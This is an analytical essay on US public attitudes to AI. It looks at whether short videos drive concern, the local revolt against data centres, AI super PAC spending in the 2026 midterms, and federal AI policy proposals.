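Nearly all of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both events got heavy news coverage. AI-generated clips became common in feeds mostly after that, while overall concern stayed flat. This timing makes it less likely that short videos are the main cause of concern about AI.

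Answers to other questions have changed more recently. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup found that views on whether AI does more harm than good also worsened in the past year. Pew's separate question on whether people are more concerned or excited about AI can miss an increase in concern among those who were already more concerned.

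Question wording also affects how negative the results are. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that recruit their participants at random. All five found more negative than positive views, but the margins varied widely. Pew's question includes a middle option, and its ratio of concerned to excited people is more than five to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

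Roser left out polls whose participants sign themselves up, because these can go badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% with a random sample. (Hoes and Gilardi and Hou and colleagues recruited from a website of this kind. That matters less in an experiment, because it compares randomly assigned groups drawn from the same pool.)

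### What people worry about most

In September 2026, 38% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But people can say they are concerned about almost any serious problem a pollster raises, and "somewhat concerned" could describe someone who has barely thought about the question.

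A large majority of people can express concern about extinction while few rank it first when they compare dangers. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works on public awareness of AI, found that existential risk ranked lowest among people's worries about the technology. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe.

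In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, more than for air travel, meat production or cryptocurrencies. Emissions alone don't explain this ranking, because air travel emits several times as much carbon dioxide as the world's data centres do. Exaggerated clips about data centres could be part of the reason, but so could ordinary news reports and the novelty of the subject.

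Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal of the earlier gap. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 about half of each party was mainly concerned, and by 2026 the figures were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, so a decline elsewhere must have roughly offset the rise among Democrats. A feed that made everyone more afraid would not produce this pattern, but one that showed Democrats and Republicans different clips might.

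### Strong support for rules

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points since December 2025. This included majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%). Only 12% of Americans wanted less. The share who want the president and Congress to treat AI as a priority has also grown, although AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy.

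Support is higher for specific measures. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On what the companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% hold this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But in a February Pew survey, 67% distrusted the government's ability to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

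People outside the United States also support rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was weakest in China, where it wasn't statistically significant.

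People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly, while being on the left or right made no difference. Frightening clips make AI seem riskier, and Brodeur and colleagues' experiment suggests that they might also increase support for regulation, but by much less than they change beliefs.

### Social media use and views of AI

Few studies have looked for a direct link between social media use and attitudes to AI. Walter and colleagues found only that social media use was slightly associated with more favourable views of AI scientists. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) examined public knowledge of the European Union's AI rules. People who were interested in AI and searched for information about it knew more about the rules, but this knowledge did not lead directly to support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought existing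 rules went far enough.

Age differences offer an indirect test of whether TikTok raises concern about AI. According to Pew Research Center, a majority of Americans under 30 (55%) are more concerned than excited about AI for the first time. They are also the age group most likely to get news on TikTok. But their concern has only caught up with that of people aged 65 and over, very few of whom get news there, so older people evidently came to worry about AI without TikTok. Young adults may also worry because they are looking for their first jobs while employers are adopting AI.

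Even a strong correlation between watching AI warnings and fearing AI wouldn't show that the videos caused the fear. TikTok's software shows people more of what they watch, so someone already worried about AI will linger on warnings and then receive more of them. A third factor could also cause both. An unemployed graduate, for example, may have more time to scroll and more reason to resent AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that concern about AI was associated with gender, trust in science and experience with chatbots, all of which may also affect what people watch.

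A weak correlation between social media use and views on AI wouldn't show that videos have no effect. Surveys usually ask how much time people spend on social media, not which clips they see. If a video of a dancing panda makes one heavy user like AI more and a video about stolen artwork makes another like it less, the two changes would cancel out and the survey would show no link.

### A rough estimate for existential-risk videos

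Without an experiment on AI clips, reach times effect per view gives at least an order of magnitude. Free Systems collected videos with about two billion views. If a quarter of those views went to resister videos, and 8% of the resister views to existential risk, then:

2 billion × 0.25 × 0.08 = 40 million views

The United States has about 267 million adults, so this is 0.15 views per adult. If each view raised agreement with the warning by 1 to 4 percentage points, the range for successful messages in the climate megastudy, average agreement would rise by 0.15 to 0.6 points.

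Hoes and Gilardi's results fit the lower end of that range. Their five extinction headlines moved ratings by 3 to 7% of the scale, or about 1% per headline if each contributed equally.

Several things make the estimate too high or too low. The last column changes one assumption at a time.

| What the estimate ignores | Direction | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the viewers might live outside the United States | Too high | 0.08 to 0.3 points |
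| People may swipe away, watching only 28% of a clip as in the experiment by Incerti and colleagues | Too high | 0.04 to 0.17 points |
| Only a fifth of the effect might last a month | Too high | 0.03 to 0.12 points |
| The search might have found only a tenth of the views | Too low | 1.5 to 6 points |

The last row matters most, and its figure is a guess. A keyword search of two platforms over part of one year misses many videos. If the other three corrections all apply, the estimate falls below 0.02 points, and even ten times as many views would raise it only to between 0.04 and 0.17 points.

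Adopter videos might push opinion the other way. They had about 1.5 billion views, or 5.6 per American adult. If each view made the viewer 0.03 to 0.1 points less worried about AI, the adopter videos would cancel the effect of the existential-risk videos. But a funny AI clip may not change beliefs about extinction, since someone can enjoy it and still expect disaster.

Resister videos of all kinds have a larger total of 500 million views, or 1.9 per adult. That would move opinion by 1.9 to 7.5 points if people watched attentively, or by 0.5 to 2.1 points if they watched 28% of each clip. The videos make many different complaints, so they would not all move the same belief. Still, objections about art, deepfakes and jobs together could plausibly explain a small part of the recent rise in negative views, while videos about extinction probably could not on their own.

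Polls are too imprecise to check the original estimate, which is a change of at most 0.6 points. Labow's survey of 2,140 adults has a margin of error of 2.9 points, nearly five times that. Reliably detecting a 0.6-point change would take two polls of roughly 100,000 people each, and even those couldn't show whether videos had caused it.

The estimate also gives every viewer the same weight. A clip that barely changes average opinion could have a much larger effect if a journalist reports on it or a legislator's adviser sees it.

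## How videos about AI reach politics

A video can influence a law without persuading many voters. A legislator's adviser may treat the comments under it as public opinion, a journalist may report on it, or a candidate may make a similar video. No study has isolated the effect of short videos on any law about AI. The evidence covers individual steps in this process, and much of it comes from surveys, text posts and election results.

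### Mistaking comments for voters

Politicians often misjudge what their voters want. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level American politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made larger errors. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often in those years, especially Republican legislators. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same bias in most of them.

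Shannon McGregor, who studies political communication, found that journalists covering American elections used social media posts to show what the public thought (2019), and that campaign staff used online reactions alongside polls for the same purpose (2020). Neither study covered AI, but people who comment on AI videos, like people who write to legislators, are not a representative sample of voters. A personalised video feed could mislead journalists and campaign staff more than the platforms of that time did. An adviser who lingers on clips about data centres will see more of them, and may conclude that everyone is talking about them.

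Comments on Reddit can overstate the size of a majority. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to label 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Among those that took a side, about 72% opposed data centres, and these posts drew about 90% of the comments. In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

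The match between 72% and 76% is partly luck, because the labelling rules counted any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed, and many of the posts labelled "favourable" were mislabelled or made no clear argument.

Local officials may be especially prone to this kind of error. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 of them in 2022 and again in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Only 30% expected to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt they knew too little to make one. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had restricted data centers.

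### Politicians who make the videos

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ladish left a security job at Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI could evade human control. He practised talking about AI with strangers in bars and airports, and found that technical terms lost them but saying "I think we might all die" started a conversation.

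Sanders has also called for a national pause on building AI data centres. In Koyama and colleagues' sample, the seven opposing posts that named Sanders collected about 60,000 votes and comments, more than the posts containing any other phrase. A politician can therefore start an online reaction that other politicians interpret as public demand.

Candidates from both parties campaigned on data centres in 2026. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on adverts mentioning them, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, attacking "data center David Crowley". In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican primary for the House after promising to "stop data centers".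 Because these were paid adverts, they are better evidence of what candidates thought would win votes than of what people were seeing in their feeds.

### Is the data-centre revolt a cascade?

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief about a risk, whether true or false, can reinforce itself as it spreads, which they called an availability cascade. When people repeat a claim, examples of it come to mind more easily, so the claim seems more plausible. People who know little about the subject take other people's belief as evidence and repeat the claim themselves. Others keep their doubts quiet because people who voice doubts have begun to lose friends or votes. Their silence makes the belief look more widely shared than it is, and legislators respond to what looks like unanimous demand.

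Opposition to data centres looks like a good candidate for a cascade. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched 2,191 projects with 603 local restrictions, of which 534 date from 2026. Miklian's sources recorded no data-centre project in 57.5% of the counties that adopted a restriction. Either a cascade or ordinary caution would produce that pattern, and Miklian interprets it as caution. Developers also negotiate in secret, so some of those counties may have had unannounced projects.

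Real projects mattered too. Of the counties with a recorded project, 27% adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of the rest. Counties with a project were most likely to act within six months of its announcement.

In a cascade, restrictions should also spread from place to place. Miklian looked at counties that shared an opposition group with a neighbour that had adopted a restriction in the previous three months. These counties adopted their own first restriction in 5 of 54 monthly observations, compared with about one in 900 across the whole period. Most of that difference comes from timing. Nearly all the restrictions date from 2026, and by a rough calculation the ordinary rate that year was nearer one in 80. After allowing for state, month and local projects, Miklian estimated a difference of 5.8 percentage points, with a range from −1.2 to 12.7. The test is therefore inconclusive, although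 the paper's abstract describes a strong spillover.

Counties where local news had covered a project were about as likely to adopt a restriction within the next five months (11 of 82) as counties without coverage (10 of 82). Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for videos.

A secret ballot helps show whether people were hiding their doubts, because nobody can punish them for how they vote. On 3 November 2026, voters took the restrictive side on all 42 local data-centre questions that Miklian identified, typically with about 77% of the vote. Stanciuc counts 40 of 41, but the exception was a North Dakota vote on reviewing industrial projects in general, which Miklian probably left out. Places that hold such votes are likely to be more hostile than average, but the national exit poll found almost the same level of opposition, so hidden support for data centres can't have been large.

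Officials vote in public, so they face more pressure to conform. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reports that the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats, while developers were building a contested data centre there.

Residents also had grievances that didn't come from repetition. Fortune (2025) cites a consumer group's finding that Indiana households paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than the year before, and describes closed-door deals and non-disclosure agreements. Data centres are only one possible cause of the increase, but people could see it on their bills without watching a video. Higher bills and secrecy explain why so many people agreed with the restrictions, though repetition may have helped the restrictions spread so fast.

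Council votes don't always stop construction. By October 2026, developers had started 16% of the projects in counties that acted within six months, compared with 47% of other projects. But most of the projects in the first group were less than a year old. After Miklian adjusted for the projects' age and size, the gap shrank to 7.9 points, and it could be zero.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

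Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table uses figures from that article and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

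| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican). Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
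| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Public First lost its most expensive contest, the New York primary, where Leading the Future got the result it wanted. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. In South Carolina, the industry lost the competitive general-election race it had spent the most on. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made that spending an issue by nicknaming Graham "Data Center Darline".

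Win rates make the networks look more successful than they were. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the time of a CNBC report, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry achieves similar figures by mostly backing favourites. Its main super PAC network won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups were also cautious by autumn, and shortly before the election only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

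In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes the Democrats' winning control of Congress partly to anger over data centres. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This evidence may overstate the effect of AI, because people tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

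The results also bear on the prediction that voters will follow their party's leaders on AI. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Yet 29 of the 38 places whose ballots Miklian could match to past results had voted for Trump in 2024, and all of them rejected or restricted data centres. Republican voters evidently didn't follow their representatives in Washington on data centres, although Republican candidates such as Tiffany and Gray led them in the other direction.

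### From "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

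Trump's tone changed more than his policy, which still relies on voluntary action. The election, the polls and the companies' own lobbying could each explain the change, and the sequence of events offers no specific evidence that videos caused it.

Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

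Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, none of them law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
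- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The accord and the proposals deal mainly with what the most powerful models might do, which is a minor topic in the Free Systems sample of short videos.

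| Topic | Share of views of videos objecting to AI | Main political response |
|---|---|---|
| Creative theft | 22% | Not a focus of the accord or the three proposals |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | A 2025 federal law covers intimate deepfakes |
| Job losses | 13% | Not a focus of the accord or the three proposals |
| Existential risk | 8% | The accord and the three proposals, in part |
| Energy and data centres | 6% | 603 local restrictions and 42 ballot votes |

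Data centres had the smallest share of views in the table but provoked the most local action, probably because councils can refuse building permits and have no power over chatbots. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If so, a video about stolen artwork might lead someone to vote against a data centre, and comparing views and local action topic by topic would miss the connection.

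Congress seems to have first heard about catastrophic AI risk from think tanks and research groups that donors had funded for years, rather than from videos. Videos may have made it easier for legislators to raise the subject.

### Who distorts the debate

David Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" turned the public against AI has some basis, since safety groups pay creators. But American concern about AI jumped in 2023, before most of those payments began in 2025. Existential risk also still ranks last among people's worries about AI, which would be surprising if the campaign were as powerful as Sacks suggests.

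Chris Lehane of OpenAI has made a more serious accusation, blaming "doomers" and their rhetoric for a petrol bomb thrown at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One attack can't show how such warnings affect the millions of people who hear them.

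Critics of the industry think its money is what distorts the debate. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The midterms suggest that the companies' money couldn't overcome opposition on a subject voters cared about. It may have more effect on technical questions that few voters follow, and backing safe winners buys goodwill in Congress even if it changes nobody's mind. But the divide isn't simply between the industry and the public, since super PACs on the safety side had outspent their opponents by nearly $28 million to $22 million by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

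Both sides of the data-centre fight have also called their opponents fake. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups blame bots linked to China for intensifying the opposition. Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media openly promoting the message that data centres take power and water from ordinary Americans. An opinion piece in The Spectator calls claims of foreign funding bogus. The ballot results support its view that the opposition is real, although foreign state media can still amplify complaints they did not start.

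Supporters of data centres have also disguised themselves. Fauquier Forward, which promotes data centres to residents of a Virginia county, has posted dozens of TikTok videos. The contact on its Facebook page was a co-founder of a data-centre developer, according to Tech Policy Press.

Merve Hickok objects to policymakers' approach as well as to the money on both sides. In Hickok's view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or, like the Trump administration, push back against. The three congressional proposals fit part of this complaint, since they concentrate on advanced models and not on civil rights. But the division doesn't yet follow party lines closely. In Newsweek's ratings, members' records on AI were mixed within both parties, and only data centres showed a clear partisan gap.
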